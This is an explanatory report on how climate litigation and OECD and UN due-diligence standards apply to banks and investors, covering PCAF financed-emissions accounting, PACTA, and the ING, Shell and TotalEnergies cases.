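# Climate-change precedents for due diligence by banks and investors on global risks with many contributors

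## What is due diligence, and why do global risks with many contributors strain it?

In the field of responsible business, due diligence is the continuing process by which a company identifies, prevents, reduces and accounts for harm connected with its business. The phrase comes from commerce, where buyers protect themselves by inspecting a firm's books before buying the firm. Due diligence in the newer sense protects other people, such as workers and neighbours, whether or not the harm costs the company money.

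The textbook cases of due diligence involve fairly contained harms, such as forced labour at a supplier or a poisoned river. Since 2017, campaigners have tried to apply due diligence to climate change through complaints and lawsuits against oil companies and the banks that finance them. Climate change is a diffuse global risk, a danger to people everywhere that many actors add to and no single actor controls. Courts have only begun to decide what responsibility a company bears for adding a little to such a danger, and their answer could matter for other diffuse global risks, possibly including advanced AI.

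### Two texts and one process

Most of the arguments in these cases go back to two documents. The older is the *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in June 2011. The Principles apply to every company, whatever its size or country. They say that states have a duty to protect human rights and that companies have a responsibility to respect them, even where the state fails to protect them. This responsibility is separate from legal liability, which national law still determines, and the Principles create no new obligations in international law.

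The other document comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries. Governments have addressed its Guidelines to multinational companies since 1976, and in 2011 they added the UN's model of due diligence. The current edition, *Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises on Responsible Business Conduct* (2023), is voluntary for companies, and nobody can enforce it in court on its own. Its new topics include climate change, as Ingrams notes in *The 2023 Update of the OECD Guidelines sets Stronger Standards for Companies*.

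The OECD's commentaries on the Guidelines (2023) break the process into six steps:

1. The company writes responsible conduct into its policies and management systems.
2. It identifies and assesses actual and potential harm connected with its operations, products or services.
3. It stops, prevents or reduces that harm.
4. It tracks whether its measures work.
5. It communicates what it has done.
6. It provides remedy, or helps to provide it, where appropriate.

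The UN version has the same content, arranged slightly differently. In both versions, due diligence is continuous, because risks change as a business and its surroundings change. Both also allow for triage, so a bank with thousands of clients, which cannot study each one closely, should identify the areas of greatest risk and start there. Under the UN text, the severity of a harm depends on its scale, its scope and whether anyone can put it right. A company that has taken every reasonable step will have a better defence if someone sues, but the United Nations warns companies not to assume that due diligence will automatically clear them.

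### A bank and a polluting factory

Suppose a chemical plant releases untreated run-off into a river that a village downstream drinks from, and a bank has lent the plant money. What the plant and the bank should each do depends on how they are involved, and both texts recognise three degrees of involvement.

The works *causes* the harm. Under the OECD definition for environmental damage, a company causes an impact if its activities are enough on their own to produce it. The works should stop the discharge and repair the damage.

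If the bank has only made an ordinary corporate loan, it is *directly linked* to the harm. Its services connect it to the pollution through a business relationship, but it has not added to the pollution. Lenders are usually in this position, according to the OECD's *Due Diligence for Responsible Corporate Lending and Securities Underwriting* (2019). A directly linked bank should press the works to change, but it does not owe the villagers a remedy, and its involvement does not shift responsibility away from the works.

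The bank *contributes* if its own conduct causes, facilitates or incentivises the pollution. In a hypothetical OECD example, a bank makes cost-cutting a condition of a loan, so the client puts off upgrading its treatment equipment, and run-off contaminates a community's water. Whether the bank contributed depends on how far it raised the risk, how foreseeable the harm was and what the bank did to reduce it. A bank may also facilitate harm without giving bad advice, but only if three conditions are all met: the harm was foreseeable; the bank knew that the money would probably go to the dangerous activity, or almost all of the client's business was dangerous in that way; and the bank lent without adequate checks.

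The UN human rights office also accepts that a bank can contribute to harm through finance alone. BankTrack, which campaigns on bank lending, cites the office's example of a loan for a project that will displace communities on a large scale with no safeguards in place. A contributing bank should end its contribution, work to reduce any remaining harm and help to provide remedy. Whether a bank "contributes" to harm or is only "directly linked" to it therefore affects what the bank may have to pay, and a bank can move from the second category to the first over time. If a borrower keeps polluting and the bank lends to it again, the new loan counts as evidence that the bank's due diligence is inadequate.

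The bank can use its leverage, which is a company's ability to change the conduct of another party that does harm. It could write water-treatment conditions into the loan, tie the interest rate to them, or work with other lenders. If it has too little leverage, it should seek more. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, after weighing the harm its departure might do. The OECD treats leaving as a last resort and often prefers a lender that stays and improves the borrower's conduct.

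In practice, banks and investors often have limited influence over the companies they finance. The OECD's *Due diligence essentials for responsible banking and capital markets* (2026) notes that a bank's influence usually drops once it has paid out the money, that bondholders have little say in a company's daily conduct, and that a demanding bank may lose the client to a less demanding one.

### From the river to the atmosphere

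When a bank lends to an oil company whose emissions enter the atmosphere, rather than to a chemical works that pollutes a river, much of what made the factory case manageable no longer applies.

The bank could consult the village's inhabitants. The United Nations says the purpose of assessing harm is to understand "the specific impacts on specific people, given a specific context of operations", but carbon dioxide affects everyone, including people not yet born. An individual who sues has to show that the danger will reach them in particular. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer, sued the German power company RWE over the risk that a swollen glacial lake would flood his house. Burgers recounts in *De doorwerking van internationaal recht in klimaatzaken tegen bedrijven*, a Dutch article on international law in climate suits against companies, that the claim failed only on the facts, because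 Lliuya could not prove that the house would be in substantial danger over the next thirty years.

Nobody can trace a particular tonne of carbon dioxide to a particular flood the way a chemist could trace the run-off from the pipe to the village well. The French oil company TotalEnergies based its main defence on this difficulty, according to the judgment of the Tribunal judiciaire de Paris (2026). It argued that climate change is a global risk with many causes spread over time and space, and so does not "result" from one company's activities in the legal sense. The judges agreed in part. The court's own summary, *Jugement du 25 juin 2026* (Tribunal judiciaire de Paris, 2026), says the law does not make companies responsible for climate change as such, which comes from all human activity since the industrial revolution. But the judges rejected TotalEnergies' conclusion and held that a company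 must still act on the risk according to its own situation.

If the works closes its outfall, the river clears, but the planet keeps warming if one oil company stops drilling. A competitor may sell the missing barrels, and if one bank stops lending, another may make the loans. Lawyers and economists call this market substitution, and they disagree about how much of the effect of stopping it cancels and whether it matters to the duty at all.

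The three degrees of involvement also fit climate change badly. No company *causes* climate change under the OECD definition, because no company's emissions are sufficient on their own. *Contributes* looks much more promising, since it covers activities that do harm in combination with those of others. Yet the same commentaries require a contribution to be substantial and exclude "minor or trivial contributions". Almost any company's share looks minor compared with the whole world's emissions, but a large oil producer's looks enormous compared with those of other companies. The commentaries do not specify which comparison to use, though the choice could determine whether a company counts as contributing. A bank is one step further removed, since its client is itself only one contributor among millions. In a 2019 footnote, the OECD acknowledged that "a more nuanced analysis may be needed"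 for "collective, diffuse and transboundary" harms such as climate change, but the footnote does not elaborate.

### A yardstick in place of a victim

The 2023 revision avoids this problem more than it solves it. The Guidelines now list climate change first among environmental harms. According to the OECD commentaries, companies should ensure that their emissions are consistent with internationally agreed temperature goals, based on the best available science. They should also set and report on short-, medium- and long-term targets, including absolute ones. Where a company's contribution to a harm can't readily be measured, the assessment should consider how far its conduct matches recognised standards, the applicable rules and relevant international agreements, which removes the need to identify an injured person.

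Under the OECD's *Managing Climate Risks and Impacts Through Due Diligence for Responsible Business Conduct* (2023), an investor may be directly linked to climate harm if it holds companies whose emissions are out of line with the temperature goals. The guidance deliberately does not address the harder question of when an investor contributes to that harm.

The benchmark comes from the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty. Its parties, which are states and the European Union, agreed to hold the rise in global temperature well below 2 °C above pre-industrial levels and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5 °C. Each party sets its own national plan and renews it every five years. Companies did not sign the treaty, and it sets no quotas for them. The OECD acknowledges that some agreements contain collective objectives for governments without prescribing what an individual company must do,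 which then has to be worked out from national policy, recognised standards and scientific evidence. Anyone who claims that a company must cut its emissions by a given percentage therefore has to derive that figure from a global goal.

Part of the arithmetic comes from the carbon budget, the total amount of carbon dioxide that humanity can still emit before warming passes a chosen limit. A budget can be calculated because warming rises roughly in line with all the carbon dioxide ever emitted, wherever it came from. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, estimated that the world could emit 500 billion tonnes from the start of 2020 and still have an even chance of staying within 1.5 °C. Annual emissions are around 40 billion tonnes.

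A carbon budget restores some of the lost traceability, because each tonne of carbon dioxide emitted uses up a tonne of the budget, even though it has no identifiable victim. The Tribunal judiciaire de Paris reasoned that once a company has extracted, refined and sold a barrel of oil, someone will inevitably burn it and so use up a determinable amount of the remaining budget. This reasoning does not settle who may use which part of the budget. Proposals to divide it by population, by past emissions or by the cost of cuts give very different answers, and measurement cannot determine which proposal to adopt.

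Any division also needs a rule for deciding whose tonne is whose. The usual accounting standard, the GHG Protocol, sorts a company's emissions into three scopes:

- Scope 1 covers sources that the company owns or controls, such as its furnaces and vehicles.
- Scope 2 covers the generation of the energy it buys, chiefly electricity.
- Scope 3 covers all other emissions in its value chain, from the production of the materials it purchases to the use of the products it sells.

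For an oil company, scope 3 includes emissions from the petrol that drivers burn, and is much larger than scopes 1 and 2. For a bank, it includes financed emissions, the part of a borrower's emissions that accounting rules assign to the lender, usually in proportion to the lender's share of the borrower's funding. Several companies can therefore count the same tonne. The exhaust of a diesel lorry is scope 1 for the haulier, scope 3 for the company that sold the fuel, and partly scope 3 for the banks that fund them. This overlap matters little if the purpose is to find out who could influence a tonne, but it is a problem for dividing up blame, because the shares add up to more than 100%.

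### Three ways to bring a case

Campaigners have used three main routes, and they differ a good deal in what a claimant can win.

The mildest route is a complaint to a national contact point, a government-run office that handles complaints under the OECD Guidelines. The office can bring the two sides together and publish its conclusions, but it cannot impose penalties. OECD Watch explains in *OECD Guidelines* that the governments that sign up must see that the Guidelines are implemented, but companies are free to ignore them. Campaigners filed such a complaint against the Dutch bank ING in 2017.

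In the Netherlands, claimants can also go to the civil courts and rely on the duty of care, an unwritten legal standard of conduct. Judges can use the UN and OECD texts to help decide what the standard requires, and their orders are binding. Milieudefensie, the Dutch branch of Friends of the Earth, wants the courts to make Shell cut its emissions by 45% from 2019 levels by 2030. Shell argues that lawmakers should set such limits, according to Insurance Journal's *Shell in Top Dutch Court Fight Over Call to Slash Emissions* (2026). The Hague Court of Appeal rejected Milieudefensie's claims in November 2024. The Supreme Court heard both sides on appeal on 22 May 2026 (Milieudefensie, 2026), and the case was still pending in mid-October, according to Donovan's *Big Oil on Trial* (2026). Chambers' legal guide *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026) forecasts a judgment in the second or third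 quarter of 2027.

In April 2026 Milieudefensie sued Shell again, over the company's plans to produce more natural gas, NL Times reported in *NGO files lawsuit against Shell over plans to expand natural gas production* (2026). The law firm Loyens & Loeff, in *Background of the Shell litigation*, expected Shell to file its defence later in the year. Milieudefensie is also suing ING, and it announced in *De eerste overwinning in onze Klimaatzaak tegen ING!* (2026) that the court had declared the claim admissible. That ruling allows Milieudefensie to bring the case but does not establish that the claim is sound.

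Since 2017, a French statute has imposed a duty of vigilance on large French companies, which must publish and carry out a plan to prevent serious harm to people and the environment. The UN and OECD texts help courts interpret the statute, and the Tribunal judiciaire de Paris relied on them in June 2026 when it held that the statute covers climate risk. The court gave TotalEnergies six months to add scope 3 emissions, and measures to deal with them, to its plan, but refused to set a reduction target. The suits against the bank BNP Paribas were brought under the same statute.

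No court has yet ruled on the merits of a climate claim against a bank under either the Dutch or the French route.

| Case | Route | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign groups and ING | Dutch national contact point | Complaint of 2017; closed with a final statement in April 2019 |
| Lliuya v RWE | German property law | Dismissed on the facts in May 2025 |
| Milieudefensie v Shell (first suit) | Dutch duty of care | Claims rejected on appeal in November 2024; Supreme Court judgment expected in mid-2027 |
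| Milieudefensie v Shell (second suit) | Dutch duty of care | Filed in April 2026; at an early stage |
| Milieudefensie v ING | Dutch duty of care | Admissible, September 2026; merits undecided |
| Notre Affaire à Tous and others v TotalEnergies | French duty of vigilance | Partial win for the claimants on 25 June 2026; back before the court on 21 January 2027 |
| Campaign groups v BNP Paribas | French duty of vigilance | Filed in 2023; merits undecided |

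## How much of a borrower's emissions is counted as the bank's?

Campaigners who want a bank to act on climate change usually measure its part in the problem by its financed emissions. These are much larger than the emissions from the bank's own offices and vehicles. Kee, Fouret and Harris found that financed emissions make up about 97% of all the emissions that financial companies report, in a London Stock Exchange Group study called *Financed emissions in practice*.

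Many institutions calculate their share of a borrower's emissions using the rules of the Partnership for Carbon Accounting Financials (PCAF), which a group of Dutch financial institutions founded in 2015. PCAF had more than 670 members by November 2025. Its current rules for loans and investments are in *Financed Emissions* (2025), the third edition of a standard first published in 2020.

The financial industry largely writes these rules for itself. Staff from HSBC, ING and Morgan Stanley, among others, served on the team that oversaw the third edition. The GHG Protocol, which defined the three scopes, reviewed the 2020 edition and found that it conformed to the Protocol's standard. The Protocol has since closed its review service, so it has not checked the methods that PCAF added in 2023 and 2025.

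### The attribution factor

The basic calculation has two steps:

*attribution factor = amount the bank has outstanding ÷ value of the company*

*financed emissions = attribution factor × the company's annual emissions*

For a loan, the amount outstanding is what the borrower still owes, normally on the last day of the financial year. The bank's share therefore shrinks as the borrower repays, and reaches zero with the last instalment.

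PCAF values a listed company at its "enterprise value including cash" (EVIC), which is the market value of all its shares plus the book value of its debt and of any minority interests (stakes that outsiders hold in its subsidiaries). It values a private company at the total equity plus total debt on its balance sheet. If losses have wiped out the equity, PCAF sets it at zero and attributes all the emissions to the lenders.

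Both versions count debt as well as equity, because PCAF regards lenders and shareholders as equally important to a company's funding. This also makes the shares of emissions add up to 100%. Financial analysts usually subtract a company's cash when calculating its enterprise value, but PCAF does not, because emissions would then be overcounted. In its example, a company with 50 of equity, 50 of debt and 20 of cash would have a value of 80 if cash were subtracted. Its shareholders and lenders would each report 50/80 of its emissions, or 63%, which together is more than the company emitted.

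Suppose a bank has lent €200 million to a listed oil company worth €10 billion. The company has scope 1 and 2 emissions of 20 million tonnes (Mt) a year, and scope 3 emissions of 300 Mt, mostly from customers who burn its fuel. The attribution factor is €200 million ÷ €10 billion, or 2%. The bank reports 0.4 Mt for scopes 1 and 2, and 6 Mt for scope 3.

The bank's scope 3 figure is thus fifteen times its figure for scopes 1 and 2, so its total depends heavily on whether it includes scope 3. PCAF required banks to include borrowers' scope 3 emissions for oil, gas and mining in reports published from 2021, for transport, construction and heavy industry from 2023, and for every sector from 2025. A bank that cannot get the data may explain why instead. Banks must show scope 3 separately and may not subtract carbon credits that borrowers have bought to offset their emissions.

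The calculation changes if the bank knows what the money is for, because PCAF's principle is to "follow the money" as far as possible. If the €200 million pays for half the cost of a self-contained gas-fired power plant, the bank counts half of the plant's emissions and ignores the rest of the company's. If it pays for half of a wind farm, the bank counts almost no emissions, even though the borrower sells oil. For a general corporate loan, the bank counts a share of the whole company's emissions, whatever the company spends the money on.

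### When the share price moves

The oil company's value is in the denominator, so the bank's figure changes with the stock market. If the company's value rises from €10 billion to €12.5 billion while it pumps and sells the same amount of oil, the factor drops to 1.6% and the bank's scope 3 figure falls from 6 Mt to 4.8 Mt.

| Situation | Attribution factor | Scopes 1 and 2 | Scope 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
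| Loan of €200 million, company worth €10 billion | 2% | 0.4 Mt | 6 Mt |
| Company's value rises to €12.5 billion | 1.6% | 0.32 Mt | 4.8 Mt |
| Company's value falls to €8 billion | 2.5% | 0.5 Mt | 7.5 Mt |
| Value rises to €12.5 billion and the bank lends €50 million more | 2% | 0.4 Mt | 6 Mt |

In the last row the bank has increased its lending to an oil company by a quarter, and its reported emissions have not changed.

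This is especially a problem for oil companies, whose share prices tend to rise when oil is expensive and drilling is most profitable. Lenders may therefore report a smaller portion of a company's emissions just when it has most reason to expand. New borrowing has a similar effect. If the company borrows €2.5 billion from other banks to open new fields, its total value also rises to €12.5 billion, and the first bank's figure falls years before the new fields produce anything.

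PCAF acknowledges the problem and illustrates it with four imaginary companies whose shares rise 20% in value while their emissions and debts stay the same. The rise alone cuts an investor's emissions per million dollars invested from 100 tonnes to about 90. PCAF suggests that investors adjust for the average rise in company values, which brings the figure back to about 101 tonnes. It requires them to publish the unadjusted figure too, and says more research is needed on whether the adjustment suits banks.

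PCAF's *New guidance and methods for public consultation* (2024) included a discussion paper on these swings. After the feedback, PCAF recommended in the third edition that institutions publish a "fluctuation analysis", which splits each year's change into the parts due to lending, company values and borrowers' emissions. In the oil example, the analysis would attribute the whole 1.2 Mt drop to the change in the company's value. But publishing it is only a recommendation, and without it an outsider can't easily tell whether a bank's figure fell because the bank cut its fossil fuel lending or because its borrowers' share prices rose. Kee and colleagues also warn that changes in reported figures may come from markets or a reshuffled portfolio rather than a real cut in emissions.

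The choice of date can distort the figure too. A company can draw on and repay an overdraft or a revolving credit facility many times a year. If it repays just before the bank's year-end and borrows again in January, the loan drops out of the calculation. PCAF tells banks to disclose large changes around the reporting date, and lets them publish a separate figure based on average monthly balances.

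### Money promised but not yet lent

The third edition adds an optional method for undrawn loan commitments, which are sums that a bank has agreed to lend but the client has not yet borrowed. PCAF introduced it because IFRS S2, an international climate disclosure standard, requires banks to report on such commitments.

The bank uses the undrawn amount in place of the outstanding loan. If the bank in the example has promised the oil company a further €300 million, the factor is 3%, and the bank would report 0.6 Mt for scopes 1 and 2 and 9 Mt for scope 3. PCAF describes this as a theoretical maximum because the calculation assumes that the client will draw every euro. A bank may publish a second, lower figure that allows for how much clients usually draw. If it expects this client to draw a third of the money, the scope 3 figure falls from 9 Mt to 3 Mt.

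Banks must report these undrawn figures separately from their ordinary financed emissions, which makes sense for accounting because nobody has spent the money yet. But the undrawn figures may be more useful for due diligence, because a bank usually has more leverage before it pays out the money than afterwards.

The other additions cover securitised loans, the debt of regions and cities, and funds or bonds that finance a pool of specific assets. A region has no share price or equity, so PCAF divides the loan by the region's economic output instead. PCAF acknowledges that this compares a stock of debt with a yearly flow of income.

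### Bonds that the bank sells to others

A large oil company raises money by selling bonds and shares to investors as well as by taking out loans. It pays banks to advise on the price, find buyers and manage the sale, which is called underwriting. The bank's involvement usually lasts days or weeks, and the investors then hold the securities, so the ordinary formula assigns the bank zero emissions for this work.

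That would be a big omission. Business Recorder's *Banks get carbon emissions standard they sought for stock, bond deals*, a Reuters report, cites the Sierra Club, an American environmental group, which found that two-thirds of US banks' financing for fossil fuel expansion came through underwriting. PCAF covers the activity in a separate standard, PCAF's *Facilitated Emissions* (2023), with this formula:

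*facilitated emissions = amount the bank arranged ÷ value of the company × 33% × the company's annual emissions*

If the bank arranges €200 million of a bond issue for the oil company, it reports 2% × 33% × 300 Mt, or about 2 Mt of scope 3 emissions, and only in the year of the sale. A ten-year bond gives the company the use of the money for as long as a ten-year loan with the whole sum due at the end. But a bank that lent €200 million on those terms would report 6 Mt every year, or 60 Mt in total, if the company's value and emissions stayed constant.

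There are good reasons to count only part of the emissions as the underwriter's, but they don't justify 33% in particular. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, points out that an underwriter generally provides no funding of its own and plays only a short-term role. Investors who buy the bonds and follow PCAF also have to count the emissions in full.

PCAF says it based the 33% weighting on work by the Basel Committee, which sets international banking rules, on how important different banking activities are to the financial system. According to American Banker's *Banks propose disclosing just 33% of capital markets emissions*, the 33% figure was a compromise that ended a months-long stalemate in PCAF's working group. Other proposals were 17%, which reflected capital markets' share of all industry financing, and 100%, which climate activists wanted. In the example, the underwriter would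 report about 1 Mt at 17% and 6 Mt at 100%. Banks may publish the 100% figure alongside the 33% one.

The underwriting standard leaves out government bonds, green bonds and advice on mergers. The December update that PCAF (2025) announced covered only loans, investments and insurance, so the underwriting rules still date from 2023.

### Why the same tonne appears more than once

The attribution factor divides a company's emissions among its lenders and shareholders so that their shares add up to 100% and they do not count the same tonne twice. It cannot prevent double counting across companies whose scopes overlap, so a bank that lends to both a haulier and its fuel supplier counts the same exhaust emissions twice.

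PCAF identifies several other overlaps. A bank that lends to a region takes a share of everything emitted there, including by companies that it also finances. Two banks that lend to each other could in theory pass the same emissions back and forth without end, so PCAF allows each to ignore the other's loan to it. The 33% that underwriters count comes on top of the 100% that the company's lenders and investors already count.

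PCAF prefers to count every emission that a loan is indirectly involved in, because it believes this gives banks the right information when they decide whom to lend to. The emissions counted for different companies therefore overlap, and PCAF asks banks to report scope 3 separately so that readers can see where. Assigning each tonne only to whoever burns the fuel would have avoided the overlap, but the lender to the oil company would then report 0.4 Mt and omit the 300 Mt from the company's products, which are the main reason the loan matters to the climate.

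PCAF also argues that double counting is fair because every institution that uses the method is equally exposed to it. This is less convincing, because a bank that lends to an oil producer, a refinery and an airline may count the emissions from the same barrel of oil three times, while a bank that mostly provides mortgages will have far less overlap.

Because of the overlap, the sum of all banks' financed emissions can't be compared with the world's emissions, and a bank's scope 3 figure is not its share of the remaining carbon budget.

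### How good are the data?

A bank knows how much it has lent, but it often has to estimate what the borrower emits. PCAF grades the evidence from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). For business loans, the grades work like this:

| Score | Where the emissions figure comes from |
|---|---|
| 1 | The company reports its emissions, and an outside auditor has verified them |
| 2 | The company reports unverified emissions, or the bank calculates them from the company's energy use |
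| 3 | The bank calculates them from the company's output, such as tonnes of steel |
| 4 | The bank multiplies the company's revenue by an average for its sector |
| 5 | The bank knows only the size of its own loan, and applies sector averages to that |

PCAF recommends that banks publish an average score, weighted by the size of each loan. Its sample portfolio of two oil and gas companies and four cattle farms scores about 3.0 overall, and the oil and gas loans alone score about 3.5. A score describes the kind of evidence a bank used but gives no margin of error. At score 5, a bank would assign the same emissions to two oil companies that borrowed the same amount, even if one were far dirtier.

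Companies often publish their emissions later than their accounts, so PCAF allows a bank to combine, for example, its loans at the end of 2019 with a borrower's emissions from 2018.

Kee and colleagues found that about 35% of more than 550 financial companies in the FTSE All-World share index disclosed financed emissions in 2024, up from 10% in 2020. The companies that disclose cover different parts of their business. Listed shares and corporate loans are fairly well covered, but government debt, private equity and structured products are not. Small companies are particularly difficult for banks because they make up much of the loan book and many don't report on climate.

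The study uses two hypothetical banks to show how misleading headline emissions figures can be. Bank X reports 800,000 tonnes, which covers 85% of its assets and includes some scope 3 emissions. Bank Y reports 350,000 tonnes, which covers 40% of its assets and leaves out scope 3. Bank Y also reports fewer tonnes per million dollars, 75 against Bank X's 125, but its figure is an average for the whole portfolio, while Bank X's covers only energy clients. A reader who looked only at the headline figures would think Bank Y was cleaner, though its figures may be lower because it counted fewer emissions.

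### PACTA: comparing plans with a climate scenario

Even a perfectly accurate figure for emissions in tonnes would not show whether a bank's clients are changing fast enough. PCAF leaves benchmarks and targets to other methods. The think tank 2° Investing Initiative developed a prominent one, the Paris Agreement Capital Transition Assessment (PACTA). Some banks, including ING, have adopted both PCAF and PACTA.

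PACTA measures what a bank's clients make and how they make it in a few high-emitting sectors, such as power, oil and gas, coal, cars, steel and cement. The bank matches its loans to companies in those sectors and uses data on what each company produces now and plans to produce over the next five years. It weights the companies by the size of its loans to them and compares the result with a scenario in which the world meets a given temperature goal.

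For electricity, the comparison might show that coal makes up 30% of the generating capacity behind a bank's loans and will make up 27% in five years, but the scenario allows only 20% by then. For oil, the scenario might require a 10% cut in production while the bank's client plans to raise it by 5%. In both cases PACTA shows the gap between the clients' plans and the scenario, and does not assign any tonnes of emissions to the bank.

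The two methods therefore react differently to the same events:

| Event | Financed emissions under PCAF | Result under PACTA |
|---|---|---|
| The oil company's share price rises | Fall | No change |
| The oil company plans new fields | No change until its emissions rise | Gets worse |
| The bank doubles all its loans | Roughly double | No change |
| The bank sells its oil loans to another bank | Fall | Oil loans drop out of the comparison |

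PACTA suits a duty that concerns the direction of a client's business, because it is forward-looking and unaffected by share prices. It also gives the bank a specific issue to raise with the client, such as a planned oil field. However, it does not measure the scale of the bank's lending, so a bank could lend ever more to the same oil companies without its result getting worse.

The result also depends on the scenario, because scenarios differ in how quickly they phase out each fuel. When PACTA applies a scenario's rate of decline to each producer, the largest producers keep the largest shares of the remaining production. A producer in a poor country that has only just started drilling might well object to dividing the carbon budget this way.

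### What the tonnes mean

Financed emissions are allocated to a bank according to its share of a borrower's funding. In the example, the bank supplies 2% of the oil company's funding, so it is assigned 2% of the emissions from the company's products, or 6 Mt. This figure does not estimate the effect of the bank withdrawing. If the bank sold the loan to another bank, 6 Mt would move from the first bank's total to the second's, and the emissions from the oil company's products would not change. The formula can also understate a bank's influence. If the €200 million were the last piece of funding needed for a field whose oil would emit 20 Mt a year, and nobody else would provide it, the bank's decision would affect emissions far more than its 2% share suggests.

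Measuring the effect of a loan requires comparing the world with the loan to the world without it. PCAF makes this comparison only for "avoided emissions", such as those from coal power that a new wind farm displaces. The third edition moves the method for calculating them into separate, optional guidance, and banks are not allowed to subtract avoided emissions from their financed emissions.

PCAF's wording sometimes blurs the distinction. It describes financed emissions in one place as those "caused by the financial institution's loans and investments", and says in another that debt and equity both "contribute" to a borrower's funding and so indirectly to its emissions. PCAF doesn't use either word in the sense that the UN and OECD texts do, and its formula cannot change a bank's classification from *directly linked* to *contributes*. The formula assigns the bank the same 6 Mt whether it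 questioned the oil company closely about its plans and attached conditions to the loan or asked nothing. The OECD's test for contribution does take such precautions into account.

The figure is still evidence of where a bank should look first. A bank that finds most of its financed emissions in a few dozen oil and gas clients can hardly argue that it did not know where its greatest climate risks were. But a claimant who relies on a total such as the 260 Mt attributed to ING needs further evidence to show that a court order against the bank would reduce global emissions by any particular amount.

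## What did the Dutch OECD contact point ask of ING?

In May 2017 the campaign groups Oxfam Novib, Greenpeace, BankTrack and Milieudefensie complained to the Dutch national contact point that ING published no figure for the emissions it financed. They argued that the OECD Guidelines required the bank to disclose those emissions and set targets for cutting them. The contact point answered in April 2019 that the Guidelines require banks to make some effort to set climate targets. It did not decide whether ING had breached the Guidelines.

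### The complaint

The 2011 edition of the Guidelines, then in force, did not mention climate change, so the groups had to rely on general provisions. Oxfam Novib's *Complaint against ING for violation of the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises* gives their case in full.

On disclosure, they pointed out that ING reported the emissions of its own offices but not those of the companies and projects it financed. They cited an OECD commentary that encourages companies to report in areas where standards are still developing, such as indirect greenhouse gas emissions. This was a fairly weak basis for alleging a breach, because ignoring encouragement does not obviously break a rule.

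The groups had a stronger case on targets. The environment chapter said that companies should set measurable objectives and, where appropriate, targets. It added that the targets should, where appropriate, be consistent with international environmental commitments. ING had no target for its financed emissions, and the groups wanted one in line with the Paris Agreement.

They also called ING's claim to have been "climate neutral since 2007" misleading, because it left out the emissions of the bank's borrowers.

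The groups cited research which found that, of ING's loans and underwriting for energy companies between 2009 and 2014, about $24.5 billion went to fossil fuels and $2.9 billion to sustainable energy. ING stopped taking on new coal plants and mines in 2015, but it still planned to finance four coal plants because talks about them had begun earlier. French banks had already withdrawn from one of the four, Cirebon 2 in Indonesia.

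The groups asked ING to promise by September 2017 that, by the end of 2018, it would publish its total direct and indirect emissions and set targets consistent with 1.5 °C.

ING called the complaint "impracticable, unnecessary, and unfounded", according to OECD Watch's case record. Arnaud Cohen Stuart, the bank's head of business ethics, explains its position in Alfsen's *Groundbreaking climate change complaint*, an article published by Norway's contact point. He says nobody at the time had the methods or data to measure the emissions behind a lending portfolio. The groups had anticipated this objection. They noted that PCAF expected to finish its method in September 2017 and suggested that ING commit to using it.

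The contact point accepted the complaint on 14 November 2017. Acceptance meant only that it considered the issues worth discussing under the Guidelines, but no contact point had accepted a climate complaint before. Offices in Germany and Norway had rejected earlier complaints against Volkswagen, Vattenfall and Statoil as outside the scope of the Guidelines, as Aristova, Higham and colleagues (2024) recount in *Corporate Climate Change Responsibilities under the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises*. The Dutch office acknowledged that methods for calculating emissions were still in development, but did not think this should prevent a dialogue. Both sides agreed to mediation. Pim Brouwer, a lawyer at ING, told Alfsen that the talks soon became less adversarial and that the bank was able to bring in outside experts.

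### A duty to try

The mediation ended on 19 April 2019 with a seven-page final statement, the Dutch National Contact Point's *NCP Eindverklaring melding NGO's versus ING* (2019). In the most important sentence, which it repeated in its *Evaluation of the NCP Final Statement dated 19 April 2019* (2020), the contact point told commercial banks, including ING, to "put effort into defining, where appropriate, concrete targets", and said the Guidelines "demand" this. The targets should help move a bank's impact towards alignment with national policies and international environmental commitments, of which the contact point considered the Paris Agreement the most relevant.

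This wording closely follows the environment chapter, including the phrase "where appropriate". The contact point's main step was to apply the chapter to a bank's lending, although ING might have argued that the chapter covered only the bank's own offices.

The complainants announced a stronger version the same day. BankTrack's press release *Dutch NCP on OECD Guidelines* says the Guidelines demand that ING "formulates concrete climate goals" in line with the Paris Agreement.

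The difference matters most for a bank that has worked seriously on targets but still lacks a sound one for oil and gas. Lawyers distinguish an obligation of means, which is a duty to take reasonable steps, from a duty to reach a result. The bank may comply under the contact point's wording, but under the complainants' version it does not comply until it has the target. The complainants also left out "where appropriate", which allows some lending to have no target.

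Their version spread widely. The Climate Litigation Database's *BankTrack, et al. vs. ING Bank* describes ING as "obliged" to set goals aligned with the Paris Agreement, and OECD Watch's record is similar. Two members of the Dutch parliament asked the government how it would implement what they described as a ruling that banks must set such goals. In the Tweede Kamer's *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (2019), Wiebes, the minister for economic affairs and climate, welcomed the ruling without correcting their description.

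Even the stronger version is about setting targets and would not require ING to cut its lending or financed emissions by any particular amount. The complainants also acknowledged in their press release that the contact point had not established whether ING was in violation in 2017.

ING's main objection was that financed emissions are indirect and therefore harder to measure and control than the bank's own emissions. The contact point was "sensitive to the argument". It called measuring financed emissions a new field and accepted that banks faced considerable challenges, including in setting intermediate targets. But according to a summary in the Australian National Contact Point's *Final Statement* (2021) on another bank, the Dutch contact point stressed that companies should measure and disclose even without an internationally accepted method.

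The Dutch contact point also encouraged ING to set intermediate targets, because the Guidelines call for periodic reviews and climate goals lie decades ahead. The complainants had suggested targets for years such as 2020, 2025 and 2030. The contact point did not specify any dates, and its word "encourages" is weaker than the "demand" it had used for targets in general.

### Did ING contribute to climate change?

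The contact point could reach these conclusions without deciding whether ING contributed to climate change or was only directly linked to it. The complainants had relied on the chapters on disclosure, the environment and consumers, not on the paragraphs that distinguish degrees of involvement. None of the passages the contact point quoted in 2020 puts ING in either category. Aristova and colleagues found that contact points had not dealt thoroughly with the distinction in any earlier case.

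The Dutch contact point's handling of a later complaint suggests that it still considered the question open. In July 2019 Milieudefensie and its sister organisations in Indonesia and Liberia complained about ING's loans to palm oil companies. The contact point recommended that the parties keep discussing when a direct link becomes a contribution, according to its evaluation of the case (Dutch National Contact Point, 2023). Harm from a plantation is easier to trace than harm from carbon dioxide, so the contact point probably did not consider the question settled for climate change either.

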